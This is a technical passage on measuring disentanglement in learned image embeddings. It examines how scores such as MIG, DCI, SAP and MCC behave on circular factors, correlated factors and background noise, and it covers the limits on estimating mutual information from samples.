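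**MIG** is 0.0 because the cosine and the sine are equally informative about the angle, so the best dimension has no lead over the second best. For the F with 360 directions, each holds about 7.5 of the angle's 8.5 bits, because almost every value of the cosine or sine leaves two possible angles. An embedding that contains no information about the angle also scores zero, so MIG alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

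DCI with random forests gives a modularity of 1.0 and a compactness of 0.7. Modularity is perfect because each dimension helps to predict only one angle. Each angle relies equally on two of the eight dimensions, and the entropy of an even split between two, in base 8, is 1/3, so compactness is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.7.

Adding unused dimensions to the embedding raises this compactness even though the code is unchanged. For the same cosine and sine, the formula gives 0 in an embedding with two dimensions, 0.37 with three and 0.70 with ten.

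The SAP score is about 0.6, the gap between the R² values for the sine and the cosine. If the angle runs from 0 to 360 degrees, the sine rises, falls through zero at 180 degrees and rises again. A straight line captures the overall downward trend, with an R² of 6/π², or 0.61. The cosine is symmetric about 180 degrees, so its R² is 0. The gap depends on the arbitrary choice of where the labels start. If we measure the F's angle from 45 degrees off upright and leave the embedding as it is, both R² values become 0.30 and SAP falls to 0.

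The same trend explains why the lasso falsely gives a compactness of 1.0. A linear predictor can use the sine but not the cosine, so it relies on a single dimension. When a factor has identical copies, the lasso's penalty leads it to keep one copy and discard the others, which again gives a compactness of 1.0.

MCC has the same problem as SAP. The absolute correlation between the F's angle and its sine is 0.78 if the angle labels start at 0 degrees, but 0.55 if they start at 45 degrees.

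Joshi and colleagues tested MCC on codes that spread each factor over more and more dimensions. With two dimensions per factor, its sine and cosine, MCC was about 0.85. For larger numbers of dimensions, they divided the factor's range into intervals and made each dimension active in only one. With ten dimensions per factor, the factors were still fully recoverable, but MCC was about 0.65 because a dimension active in only a tenth of the range cannot track the factor closely over the rest. DCI's modularity stayed near 1.0 throughout because each dimension still helped to predict only one factor.

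### A score for rotations

*Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues, 2020) introduces a score for factors that lie on a circle, based on the definition of disentanglement in terms of transformations.

If turning the object rotates the angle's part of the embedding, we can undo the rotation. Take the embedding of an F at 40 degrees and rotate it back by 40 degrees, then do the same for the F at every other angle. All the results should land on the embedding of the upright F. The score measures how far they scatter. For each circular factor, the steps are:

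1. Embed images for every combination of factor values, with the values of each factor evenly spaced around the circle.
2. Subtract from each embedding the average over all angles with the other factors unchanged. This removes the part that does not depend on the angle.
3. Find the two directions in which the remaining points vary most, and project the points onto that plane.
4. Rotate each point z_n back by ω times its known angle θ_n, for every whole number ω from −10 to 10.
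5. For each ω, compute the average squared distance of the rotated points from their mean, M_ω. Keep the smallest result.

As a formula,

score = min over ω of (1/N) Σ ‖Rot(−ωθ_n) z_n − M_ω‖²,

where Rot turns a point around the origin. Averaging over the factors gives the final score. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

If the embedding is the cosine and sine of the F's angle, every point rotates back to (1, 0), so the score is 0. The score is still 0 if the embedding measures the angle from 30 degrees off upright, because every point then rotates back to the same point, though not to (1, 0). If the embedding stores the angle as one number from 0 to 1, the best rotation removes only 30% of the variance.

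The whole number ω allows for embeddings that go around their circle more than once per turn of the object. An embedding that goes around twice can score 0 even though it cannot distinguish the F from its upside-down version, so the score needs to be used alongside a probe. The score also requires known angles and a dataset that covers every combination, and the published procedure handles only rotations in a plane.

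Tonnaer and colleagues tested the score on images of a square, an arrow and an aeroplane, each with two circular factors such as rotation and hue. They trained standard autoencoder methods with four code dimensions, the fewest that can hold two circles. None scored well, even on images where they did well on some of the usual scores. A method trained with a limited number of labelled rotations scored close to 0 on the square and the arrow. It also matched or beat the others on the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores and did much better on DCI, but its MIG and SAP stayed low, as expected from the arithmetic above.

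The standard methods also had low DCI scores on these images. Tonnaer and colleagues attribute this to the boosted trees that computed the importances. Trees predict circular factors poorly, so they spread importance over several dimensions. Carbonneau and colleagues measured perfect modularity on exact cosines and sines.

### How much the scores agree

Locatello and colleagues compared six scores on more than 12,000 models, which they trained using six methods, six settings per method, 50 random seeds and seven datasets. The scores were BetaVAE, FactorVAE, MIG, SAP, the modularity part of DCI, and Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score, which compares each dimension's largest mutual information with any factor to its mutual information with the other factors.

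On dSprites and its versions with random colours and with patches of *The Scream*, five of the scores ranked the models similarly. On the other datasets, including dSprites with a noisy background, they agreed mildly overall. On the noisy images, BetaVAE still agreed strongly with FactorVAE, and MIG with DCI. Ridgeway and Mozer's score ranked the models differently from the others on every dataset. The longer study by Locatello and colleagues, which covered over 14,000 models and eight datasets, also found systematic differences between the scores.

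Chance had a large effect on all of them. On average, the training method explained 37% of the variance in scores, and method and setting together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

Locatello and colleagues then tested whether a good score helps choose a model. They picked the setting with the highest score for one seed and compared a model trained with it to a randomly chosen model. The table shows how often the picked setting won or tied.

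| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Picking a setting by one score and judging it by another is therefore only modestly better than choosing at random.

Higher scores also did not reliably make later learning easier. Most scores correlated with better prediction of the factors on the dSprites variants, but not on datasets such as Cars3D. Models with higher scores did not reliably need fewer labelled examples. Locatello and colleagues caution that few of their models were well disentangled, so the benefit might appear with better disentangled models.

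Carbonneau and colleagues ran a smaller test of the choice a practitioner would face among versions of one model. They trained 36 β-VAEs on each of Cars3D and SmallNORB, combining six regularization strengths with six embedding sizes, then ranked the 36 models by each score. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some pairs of scores ranked the models in nearly opposite orders. Two people tuning the same model could therefore choose different versions even if both used scores meant to measure the same property.

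*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) reports that existing disentanglement scores reflect different characteristics of an embedding and do not reliably give high values to disentangled embeddings and low values to entangled ones.

### Correlated, missing and surplus dimensions

Trained models differ in unknown ways, so Joshi and colleagues constructed embeddings with known properties. Any wrong score on these embeddings is therefore due to the metric.

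They started with correlated factors. Suppose the brighter Fs in a dataset also tend to have larger angles, and two code dimensions both hold the sum of angle and brightness. The embedding has lost the difference between the two factors, so it cannot recover either one. If both factors have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, the correlation of each factor with its matched dimension is

√((1 + ρ)/2).

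An embedding that separates nothing has an MCC of 0.71 when the factors are independent and a nearly perfect 0.97 when their correlation ρ is 0.9. Joshi and colleagues prove that MCC also approaches 1 for less extreme mixtures as the correlation grows.

Other scores are too low on correlated factors. DCI's modularity was close to zero for embeddings that mix the factors even moderately, although a linear probe could still separate them. Even on perfect embeddings with one dimension per factor, MIG fell from about 0.8 for independent factors to about 0.2 at a correlation of 0.99, because a dimension that holds one factor then reveals almost as much about the others. Correlation did not affect the R² of a probe, but R² cannot distinguish a clean embedding from a linear mixture.

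An embedding that perfectly encodes one of ten independent factors and drops the other nine has an MCC of 1.0, because MCC covers only the matched pairs. Joshi and colleagues prove that, with enough data, DCI's modularity and compactness also reach 1 for this embedding. No dimension predicts the dropped factors, so they receive almost no importance and almost no weight in the average. With 1,000 samples, however, modularity fell as more factors were dropped. A probe's R² was about equal to the share of factors kept, so it measured the loss directly.

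Extra dimensions can also make a mixed embedding appear disentangled. Joshi and colleagues encoded five factors as dense linear mixtures, in which every dimension depends on several factors. DCI's modularity was about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many dimensions as factors and about 0.80 with ten times as many, although the mixing was of the same kind. This is probably because some of the 50 random mixtures happen to be close to a single factor, and the predictor relies on those.

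This matters for pretrained networks, which often have thousands of dimensions. Having many dimensions and few samples also raises some scores for embeddings that contain no information, as the next section discusses.

### Choosing and reporting scores

A single number cannot show whether an embedding loses information or mixes it, so it is better to score each property separately. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend DCI with random forests as the best all-round choice, because it separates the three properties and handles nonlinear relationships without binning. However, it is the slowest score they tested, and it needs careful tuning because an overfitted forest makes modularity and compactness look too low. They consider modularity more important than compactness. Recent papers often leave out some of the three scores. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) and *Steering Training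 Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) report only the modularity part of DCI.

Scores should be reported separately for each factor, because an average can hide large differences between them. For example, an embedding that represents the F's brightness and the cosine and sine of its angle, each in its own dimension, has an average MIG of 0.5. Brightness scores 1 and the angle scores 0, because the angle is circular and is spread over two dimensions.

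It helps to use more than one family of metrics and to check their assumptions. According to Joshi and colleagues, MCC, DCI and R² are all reliable when the factors are independent and the embedding has exactly as many dimensions as there are factors. They prefer R² when the factors are correlated. When the embedding has more dimensions than there are factors, they don't trust any single score, and recommend using several and comparing with an embedding whose size matches the number of factors.

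**Dimensions can be grouped when a factor needs several.** *GDLAM* (2026), which studies codes for robot actions, treats each of its model's four groups of dimensions as one unit when computing MIG, DCI and modularity. For the F, counting the cosine and sine as one unit would remove the penalty for representing the angle properly. But the grouping must be fair to every model. *GDLAM* treats each competitor's whole code as a single group, so a competitor that encodes several factors cannot count as modular, however well its individual dimensions separate them.

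Scores with the same name can be computed differently, so a report should specify the implementation, including the number of bins, the type of predictor and the number of samples. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) computes its "MCC" by fitting a small neural network from each dimension to each factor and keeping the best R² per factor. This score does not match dimensions to factors one-to-one, so the same dimension can count for several factors. For SAP, Carbonneau and colleagues use the R² of a regression for continuous factors, while Locatello and colleagues use a linear classifier.

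Many scores depend on random batches or random splits of the data, so each score needs an average and a standard deviation over several runs. Carbonneau and colleagues found that even with 10,000 samples, the FactorVAE score and DCI with random forests typically differ by about 0.03 from their values on a much larger set. A smaller difference between two embeddings may therefore be due to sampling alone.

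## Why incompressible noise defeats the standard scores

Nearly every score in the previous section compares code dimensions with labelled factors. The static behind the F has no label, so an encoder can store any amount of it without affecting the comparison. Measuring the static directly is also difficult, because it has far too many possible values for any realistic number of samples to cover.

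### The scores do not register the noise

The embedding described earlier stores the F's angle in degrees plus a scaled-down corner pixel in one dimension, and the F's brightness in another. The pixel does not obscure the angle, so the exact MIG is still 1. The FactorVAE score doesn't change either. Fixing the angle leaves a variance of about 0.08 in the first dimension, against 10,800 across the whole dataset, so that dimension still has the lowest normalized variance in every batch where the angle is fixed.

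Almudévar and Ortega tested whether the scores detect such noise, using codes they built by hand. Each code dimension was the cosine of one factor's value plus β times a random number between 0 and 1. They kept β small enough that the factor could still be recovered exactly. A score that is sensitive to nuisances should start at its maximum and fall as β grows. Of all the scores they compared, only minimality did. Sufficiency stayed constant, as it should, because the code still contained all the information about the factor.

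Minimality did not reach zero even at the highest noise level. Almudévar and Ortega attribute this to the other factors, which never entered the code. Binning probably also contributes. A continuous random number holds unlimited bits, so the exact minimality is zero for any β above zero. Sorting the code into 20 bins limits it to log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. If the factor has five levels, as in their companion experiment, it has 2.3 bits, and the score cannot fall much below 2.3/4.3 = 0.54. With 100 bins the floor would be about 0.35. Almudévar and Ortega found that more bins made minimality more sensitive to the noise. The size of the drop therefore depends on the binning as well as on the embedding.

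The nuisance in this test was also very small, with one bounded random number per dimension. The usual scores missed even this small amount of noise, but the test doesn't show that minimality can be measured when an embedding holds a thousand independent noise values.

Carbonneau and colleagues added noise in a way that damages the factor. They built a perfect code for eight factors and mixed random numbers into it:

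z = (1 − α)·v + α·n,

where v is the factor, n is uniform noise between 0 and 1, and α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0.2, a straight line can still account for 94% of the factor's variance, and at α = 0.8 for only 6%. They expected explicitness scores to fall as α grew, and most did. They wanted modularity and compactness scores to stay high, because each dimension still concerned only one factor. DCI, BetaVAE and FactorVAE were fairly robust. Information-based scores such as MIG fell, because noise pushes code values into neighbouring bins, and Carbonneau and colleagues count this as a weakness.

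Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024), in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, ran almost the same test with six factors and expected the same result. They present it as an advantage that their own modularity and compactness scores stay stable under noise. But their results for the older scores differ. FactorVAE collapsed soon after the halfway point, and DCI fell quickly as α approached 0.8. DCI depends on the choice of predictor, which may explain part of the disagreement.

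Almudévar and Ortega thus treat insensitivity to noise as a defect, while the other two groups treat it as a strength. The noise differs in the two cases. Noise that corrupts the factor lowers an explicitness score, but noise that leaves the factor recoverable, like the corner pixel, affects none of the three properties.

Tolerance is desirable, though, because most real datasets have unlabelled factors, and an embedding should not lose points for representing them. Carbonneau and colleagues simulated this by taking a perfect code for eight factors and computing the scores with fewer and fewer of the factors labelled. The code never changed, so a good score should not change either. Most scores passed this test. The exceptions included Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score, which has no way to discount a dimension unrelated to every labelled factor.

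A score that passes this test must also ignore a dimension that copies a pixel of static, because the labels can't be used to distinguish the pixel from an unlabelled factor. For example, an embedding with the cosine and sine of the angle, the F's brightness and 1,024 copied pixels has a DCI modularity of about 1, since the predictors put almost no weight on the pixels. InfoM discards dimensions that hardly vary, but the pixels vary a lot, so they stay in the average. They would affect the score, but not usefully, because a pixel has no information about any factor and its contribution depends only on estimation error.

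### Nobody can label, bin or match the noise

The experimenter who generates the F images could record the static and treat every pixel as an extra factor. The angle would then be one factor among more than a thousand, and any average over factors would mostly reflect the background.

Pixel labels would also miss noise that the encoder has mixed across pixels. Suppose a code dimension is the sum of all 1,024 background pixels. It holds about 13 bits, all noise, but shares only 0.0007 bits with any one pixel because each contributes so little to the sum. In a table of mutual information between dimensions and pixels, every entry for this dimension would be close to zero. Detecting the noise requires comparing the dimension with the whole background at once.

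Binning fails for the whole background or for any large group of dimensions. With 20 bins per dimension, ten dimensions have 20¹⁰ cells, about 10 trillion, so a million images would occupy at most one cell in 10 million. Almudévar and Ortega acknowledge that the number of bins grows exponentially with dimension, which makes their own estimates intractable for high-dimensional codes.

The resulting errors are systematic. When every image falls in its own cell, the cell identifies the image and therefore its angle, so the binned estimate of the mutual information between embedding and angle is the full 8.5 bits, even for a null encoder.

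Intervention-based scores avoid estimating information, but they need matched images. For example, measuring how the static affects an embedding requires images with the same static and different angles. Among a million images, the chance that at least one pair agrees on five chosen background pixels is about 37%. For six pixels it is 0.2%, and for the whole background it is effectively zero. An experimenter who controls the generator can make images with the same background and different angles, but nobody can do this with existing photographs.

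Matching samples on their factor values is difficult even when the factors are labelled. Carbonneau and colleagues examined a variant of the FactorVAE score that fixes every factor except one. With eight factors in ten bins each, the seven fixed factors have 10 million combinations of values, and 100,000 samples did not cover them well enough for a reliable score. This variant and another intervention-based score also rely on the assumption that codes stop varying once all the known factors are fixed, which static breaks in every image.

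### Samples cannot certify large amounts of information

Measuring minimality requires no noise labels, but it does require estimating I(Z;X), the total information a code contains about the image. This total is large whenever the code retains the noise.

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on such estimates. They consider methods that take N samples and return a lower bound, a number that the true mutual information exceeds with high confidence. The methods must be distribution-free, meaning that the guarantee holds whatever the data look like. McAllester and Stratos prove that, for N of at least 50, any such method returns at most

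2 ln N + 5 nats

with a probability of at least 96%. For a million samples, this is 32.6 nats, or 47 bits. They also derive a tighter limit of ln N, about 20 bits for a million samples, for a setting in which the method knows the joint distribution exactly but can only sample the two variables separately. The static has 8,192 bits. Under the tighter limit, each additional bit requires twice as many samples, so certifying the static would take 2⁸¹⁹² of them.

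The proof of the 47-bit limit uses the birthday paradox. Suppose a dataset has a million images, each with a different background. The backgrounds could be genuine static, or a generator could have picked each one at random from a fixed library of 150 trillion stored pictures, because a million draws from that library contain a repeat only about once in 300 attempts. The library has an entropy of 47 bits. A method that assumes nothing about the data cannot rule out the library, so it cannot guarantee that the static has more than 47 bits of entropy either.

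Underestimating the total information in an embedding inflates its minimality score, most of all for encoders that keep the most noise. An embedding that keeps the angle and the whole background has 8.5 bits about the angle out of roughly 8,200, a minimality of 0.1%. If the estimate of the total stops at 20 bits, minimality appears to be 43%, about 400 times too high. An embedding that holds only 20 bits, 8.5 of them about the angle, would get the same score.

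McAllester and Stratos also tested estimators on pairs of correlated Gaussian variables, X and Y, with 128 dimensions each, for which a formula gives the true mutual information. They trained every estimator for 3,000 steps on batches of 128 samples. The table shows results for three of them, in nats. Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) trains a network to pick a sample's true partner from a batch. MINE trains a network to distinguish true pairs from shuffled ones. The difference-of-entropies method fits one probability model to X alone and another to X given Y, then subtracts the second entropy from the first.

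| True value | CPC | MINE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.73 | 2.57 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 4.82 | 9.38 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 4.85 | 34.56 | 104.18 |

CPC cannot exceed ln 128, or 4.85 nats, and it reaches that limit in the last row. MINE gives higher estimates but is unstable when the information is large. Even these figures are optimistic, because McAllester and Stratos tuned each estimator's settings to get as close as possible to the known answer, which a user would not have.

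The limit does not apply to the difference-of-entropies method, because its estimate has no guarantee and can be too high or too low. The method assumes a family of probability models. In a test on translated sentences, it gave 54.7 bits for true pairs and −2.6 bits for shuffled ones, although mutual information cannot be negative. The Gaussian model in the table was the correct one for the data, but a deliberately wrong model did almost as well, with 104.16 nats in the last row. So one can measure large amounts of information by assuming something about the distribution. This is reasonable for the F images because the experimenter chose the noise.

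Julka and colleagues built their disentanglement score on MINE, which they describe as converging to the true mutual information between high-dimensional variables. McAllester and Stratos had already found an error in the proof of MINE's sample-size guarantee. The proof applied an inequality for bounded quantities to the exponential of such a quantity, and the number of samples actually required grows exponentially. This matters less for Julka and colleagues' score than for minimality, because the score only requires estimating information about labelled factors. One of these, the angle, has at most 8.5 bits, well under the limit for a million samples.

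Even small amounts of information can be hard to estimate when the data have many dimensions. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) tested estimators on high-dimensional variables that shared exactly 4 bits. With 16,384 samples, two versions of a diffusion-based estimator returned 131 and 412 bits. The best version of another recent method returned 3.5 bits with the same number of samples, but only 1.1 bits with 256. Without knowing the true value, a researcher would have had no obvious way to choose between 412, 131 and 3.5.

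*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) also found that estimates level off when the true value is high. Its results suggest that every distribution-free estimator needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the mutual information, including estimators that are not presented as lower bounds.

### Random codes can score well

An encoder that keeps incompressible noise needs many dimensions to hold it, and each added dimension could match a factor by coincidence. Joshi and colleagues measured this effect with a null encoder, whose codes were uniform random numbers. When the number of dimensions and the number of factors were both half the number of samples, the null encoder had an MCC of 0.83. They conclude that MCC is unreliable once the number of dimensions exceeds a tenth of the number of samples, and give the example of a language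 model with 4,096 dimensions tested on a few hundred samples.

They also derive a formula for the chance level. With n samples, the correlation between two unrelated quantities scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. MCC lets each factor choose among m dimensions, and the largest of m such correlations is about

√(2 ln m / n).

For 4,096 dimensions and 500 samples, the chance level is only 0.18, even though there are eight times as many dimensions as samples. It depends only logarithmically on the number of dimensions, so the number of samples matters far more. This chance level is worth reporting, but it is too low to be mistaken for successful disentanglement.

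The 0.83 must therefore come from a much smaller sample. Joshi and colleagues compare their formula with the observed scores at four ratios, and their formula values all correspond to m = 10. This gives the sample sizes in the second column:

| Dimensions per sample | Samples, if m = 10 | Formula | Observed MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.21 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
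| 1.0 | 10 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

Even at these sizes, the observed scores are well above what the formula predicts. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to the approximation being loose for small m and to correlations from small samples having heavier tails than a bell curve. A simpler explanation may be that they computed MCC on only 20% of the samples, the fraction they set aside for testing in scores that train a predictor. If so, 20 samples would become four. With four samples of bell-curve data, a chance correlation is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, and matching ten random dimensions to ten factors would give an MCC of roughly 0.85.

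In either case, scores that arise by chance are a serious problem when labels are scarce. Suppose an encoder has copied all 1,024 background pixels and lost the F's brightness. With 100 labelled images, the best-matching pixel would by chance have a correlation of about 0.37 with the brightness. With 10,000 images, this falls to 0.04.

More data does not always help. In Carbonneau and colleagues' noise test, DCI with lasso predictors scored pure noise above 0.3 on both modularity and compactness, even with 20,000 samples and only eight dimensions. The lasso sets some of its tiny, meaningless weights to zero and leaves others. DCI then divides each weight by the total, so the scores no longer reflect how small the weights were. One surviving weight out of eight looks the same as a dimension devoted to a single factor. A probe's R² avoids this problem because it measures predictions on new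 samples, and it stayed near zero throughout Joshi and colleagues' null-encoder test.

### Probes and distances disagree

Noise can also make two reasonable tests give opposite results for the same embedding. Suppose the first two dimensions of a 66-dimensional embedding are the cosine and sine of the F's angle, and the other 64 are independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

A linear probe recovers the angle perfectly. For each output, it needs a weight of 1 on the right dimension and 0 on everything else, and 67 labelled images are enough to find these weights exactly.

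Now consider the distance between two embeddings. For two random angles, the expected squared distance on the circle is 2. Each noise dimension adds twice its variance, or 0.5, so the total is

2 + 64 × 0.5 = 34.

The angle accounts for 2 of the 34 units, about 6%. Two images with the same angle have an expected squared distance of 32, and two with opposite angles have 36. The noise makes these distances vary by more than this difference of 4. As a result, an F is closer to one pointing the opposite way than to one at exactly the same angle about 28% of the time.

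Any method that relies on neighbours therefore does badly. In a set of 1,000 images, the nearest neighbour's angle would be wrong by roughly 40 degrees on average, compared with 90 degrees for guessing. Plotting programs such as t-SNE and UMAP, which try to keep neighbours together, start from the same distances, so their plots would mostly reflect the noise.

A plot along the two directions of greatest variance would still show the ring in this case, because the cosine and sine each have a variance of 0.5 and each noise dimension has only 0.25. Once the standard deviation of the noise exceeds 0.71, the noise dimensions have the greater variance. At 0.8, each has a variance of 0.64, so the plot shows two directions of noise and no ring, while the linear probe still recovers the angle perfectly.

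| Test | Noise of 0.5 | Noise of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for cosine and sine | exact | exact |
| MIG for the angle | 0 | 0 |
| Angle's share of expected squared distance | 6% | 2% |
| Typical error of the nearest neighbour among 1,000 | about 40° | about 65° |
| Plot along the two directions of greatest variance | ring | no ring |

MIG is zero in both columns because the cosine and sine tie for the highest mutual information with the angle, which has nothing to do with the noise. Someone who ran only MIG and a neighbour test would conclude that the encoder had largely lost the angle.

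Persistent homology fails for the same reason as the neighbour test. In the noisy-circle experiments in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, the failure changed with the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, noise pushed some points into the middle of the circle, so the loop filled in too early. In 20 dimensions, the middle stayed empty, but the noise moved neighbouring points apart and the loop formed later. In 50 dimensions, the true loop could not be distinguished from the many spurious ones. Someone who found no loop in such an embedding could not tell whether the encoder had lost the angle or had kept it and added noise.

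## Measuring how much noise the embedding retains

Labels and samples help little in measuring how much noise an embedding retains, but an experimenter who generates the images can replace the noise while keeping factors such as angle fixed. Most workable tests rely on this. Some measure variance, some measure information in bits, and some measure how much the noise degrades a probe's performance, so they can give conflicting results for the same embedding.

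### Fresh-noise variance share

The simplest test extends fresh-noise pairs to any number of copies:

1. Take a set of clean images and add K independent noise fields to each one.
2. Embed all the noisy copies with the frozen encoder, with any random parts such as dropout switched off.
3. For each clean image, compute the variance of its K embeddings around their average, dividing by K − 1. Sum over the code dimensions and average over the images.
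4. Divide by the total variance of the embeddings across the whole dataset.

The result is the share of the embedding's variance that comes from noise. All the factors must stay fixed within a set of copies. If the F's brightness also varied, the test would count brightness as noise.

In the embedding with the cosine and sine of the angle and 64 noise dimensions of standard deviation 0.5, the circle has a total variance of 1 and the noise has 64 × 0.25 = 16, so the noise share is 16/17, or 94%. With fresh-noise pairs (K = 2), dividing the mean squared distance within pairs, 32, by the mean squared distance between random images, 34, gives the same figure.

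Patil and Wang (2026), in *Breaking Noise Shortcuts in Self-Supervised Learning via Noise-Aligned View Generation*, ran this test with eight noise draws per image on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Their encoders learned without labels by matching two altered views of the same noisy image, and an encoder can improve the match by encoding the noise that both views share. The noise share, averaged over three training methods, was 0.021 under weak Gaussian noise and 0.115 under strong.

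The measurement takes K encoder passes per image, so 1,000 images with eight copies each take 8,000 passes. The textbook version of this analysis takes a ratio of sums of squares, which makes the noise share too low by a factor of 1 − 1/K because an average of K noisy embeddings still contains some noise. An embedding of pure noise would get 0.875 with eight copies and 0.5 with two, instead of 1. Dividing by K − 1 in step 3 avoids this.

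#### Rescaling changes the answer

If the encoder's last layer divides the 64 noise dimensions by 100, the embedding holds the same information, and a linear probe can undo the change. But the noise variance falls from 16 to 0.0016, and the noise share falls from 94% to 0.16%. Rescaling every dimension to variance 1 instead gives a noise share of 64/66, or 97%.

The right measure of retained noise depends on how the embedding will be used. Nearest-neighbour search uses raw distances, so the raw noise share is the relevant measure. For probes and other methods that can reweight the dimensions, the measure should not depend on scale.

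Computing a separate noise share for each dimension removes the effect of scale. In the example, two dimensions have a share of 0 and 64 have a share of 1. But the method fails if the encoder mixes its dimensions. A rotation can spread the circle evenly over all 66 dimensions, so that each is about 94% noise even though two noise-free directions still exist.

Parra, Haufe and Dmochowski (2018), in *Correlated Components Analysis*, describe a method that finds such directions. It comes from brain research, where several people watch the same film and researchers look for combinations of sensors that follow the same course in everyone. Here the clean images take the place of moments in the film, and the noise draws take the place of viewers. Let C_total be the covariance matrix of the embeddings, and C_pair the covariance between the embeddings of two noisy copies of the same image. The method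 solves

C_pair v = ρ C_total v.

Each solution v is a direction in the embedding, and ρ is the correlation between the two copies along it. A direction that the noise does not affect has ρ = 1, and a direction of pure noise has ρ = 0, so 1 − ρ is the fraction of the variance along that direction that comes from noise. In the example, ρ is 1 for two directions and 0 for 64. Applying an invertible linear map to the embedding, such as rescaling its coordinates, does not change these values.

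The method can find directions that appear reproducible only by chance. With 66 pure-noise dimensions and pairs from 1,000 images, the best direction would have a ρ of about 0.35 on the images used to find it. Finding the directions on half of the images and computing ρ on the other half avoids this problem. C_total must also be invertible, so constant or duplicate dimensions must be dropped first.

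The per-dimension shares are still useful because people who interpret an embedding read its dimensions as they are. Ridgeway and Mozer train embeddings with a closely related ratio, the variance between two classes divided by the variance within them. They compute it separately for each dimension so that it depends on the choice of axes, which encourages each factor to line up with particular dimensions.

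#### Small shares and unavoidable shares

A noise share of exactly zero means that none of the sampled noise affected the embedding, but the embedding can retain many bits of noise even when the share is tiny. In the dimension that stores the angle plus a scaled-down corner pixel, the noise share is below 0.001%, although the pixel supplies nearly half of the bits. Linear rescaling cannot change this share because both quantities are in the same dimension.

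If the noise covers the F, even an ideal encoder has some noise share. For an ideal encoder that outputs the cosine and sine of the most probable angle, small errors produce a share of about 0.25% at noise strength s = 0.5. At s = 1, the share is about 8%, mostly because the encoder occasionally gets the F upside down. An encoder near these figures has little room for improvement, so the ideal share should be reported alongside the measured one.

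### Probing for the noise

If a probe can recover the angle from an embedding, it seems natural to train another to recover the noise and, if that probe fails, to conclude that the embedding has dropped the noise.

This works when the nuisance has a few labelled values. In *Unified Adversarial Invariance*, Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained a network to split its embedding of a face photograph into one part for the person's identity and another for everything else. They then trained a separate two-layer network to predict the lighting, in five categories, from each part. Its accuracy was 0.24 from the identity part, close to the 0.20 expected from random guessing, and 0.89 from the other part.

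The same procedure gives a misleading answer for static. Suppose the 1,024 background pixels are independent Gaussians with variance 1, and an encoder outputs 64 weighted sums of all of them. Every weight is +1/32 or −1/32, with signs chosen so that the 64 sums are uncorrelated. This embedding contains only noise and no information about the F.

Now train a probe to predict one pixel. Each output has a correlation of ±1/32 with that pixel, so it explains 1/1,024 of the pixel's variance. The 64 uncorrelated outputs together explain

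64 / 1,024 = 6.25%.

A nonlinear probe can do no better, because the best predictor for Gaussian variables is linear. With only 1,000 training images, the linear probe's R² on new images falls from 6.25% to about zero because of errors in its 64 fitted weights.

The embedding here consists entirely of static, even though the probe's R² is only 6.25%. The R² is the share of the static that the embedding retains, and it is low because the encoder discarded about 94% of the static. To measure how noisy the embedding is, we need the share of the embedding that is static, which here is 100%.

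There are two ways to fix the test. One is to add up the R² values instead of averaging them. The sum over all pixels is 1,024 × 0.0625 = 64, the number of noise dimensions. The other is to reverse the probe and predict each code dimension from the pixels, which gives an R² of 100% for every dimension. The reversed probe has 1,024 weights per output, so it needs several thousand images, and the experimenter must have recorded the static. It also misses nonlinear dependence. For example, a dimension that multiplies two pixels together is pure noise, but a linear probe on the pixels explains none of its variance. The fresh-noise test detects such a dimension and needs no record of the static.

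### The discriminator test

Achille and Soatto estimate the mutual information between an embedding and a known nuisance, in bits or nats, by training a network to recognise which nuisance goes with which embedding.

They placed ten squares of 4 by 4 pixels at random on each MNIST digit and trained classifiers to name the digit. The embedding z was the output of a late layer, 9,408 numbers in all. The nuisance n was an image of the ten squares alone. A second network, the discriminator, received an embedding and a picture of squares. In half of the cases the two came from the same image, and in the other half they did not. If D is the discriminator's probability that a pair is mismatched, the information is

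I(z;n) ≈ average over matching pairs of log [(1 − D) / D].

If the discriminator assigns D = 0.1 to a matching pair, that pair contributes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, to the estimate. A discriminator that cannot distinguish the two kinds of pair outputs 0.5 every time, which makes the estimate zero.

Achille and Soatto trained a series of classifiers with increasingly tight limits on how much information their weights could store about the training data. As the limit tightened, the estimated information about the squares fell, while the information about the digit stayed constant. The estimates were below the upper bound from their theory but followed a similar curve.

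They add that the method has no guarantee of accuracy. A poorly trained discriminator finds no connection and returns an estimate near zero, even for an embedding full of noise. In the 64-sum example, the discriminator would have to learn the sign patterns of the sums before it could match any embedding to its static. If the embedding retains all of the static, a good discriminator identifies every pair with near certainty, so D approaches zero and the estimate depends mainly on how extreme the network's outputs are.

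The clutter was also a much easier nuisance than static. Each square has 625 possible positions, so ten interchangeable squares have about 71 bits of entropy, while the static behind the F has 8,192. Since we can certify only a few dozen bits from samples, estimates for static are useful mainly for ranking encoders with the same discriminator, training time and number of images.

The test can also miss noise that is entangled with the factor. Suppose a code dimension is 1 when either the F's angle is above 180 degrees or the corner pixel is brighter than average, but not both, and 0 otherwise. The dimension alone gives no information about the pixel, so I(z;n) is zero, but together with the angle it determines whether the pixel is bright. Nuisances-invariance concerns how much information the embedding carries about the noise when the angle is known. The discriminator estimates this quantity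 if it receives the true angle along with the embedding, provided that the static is independent of the angle.

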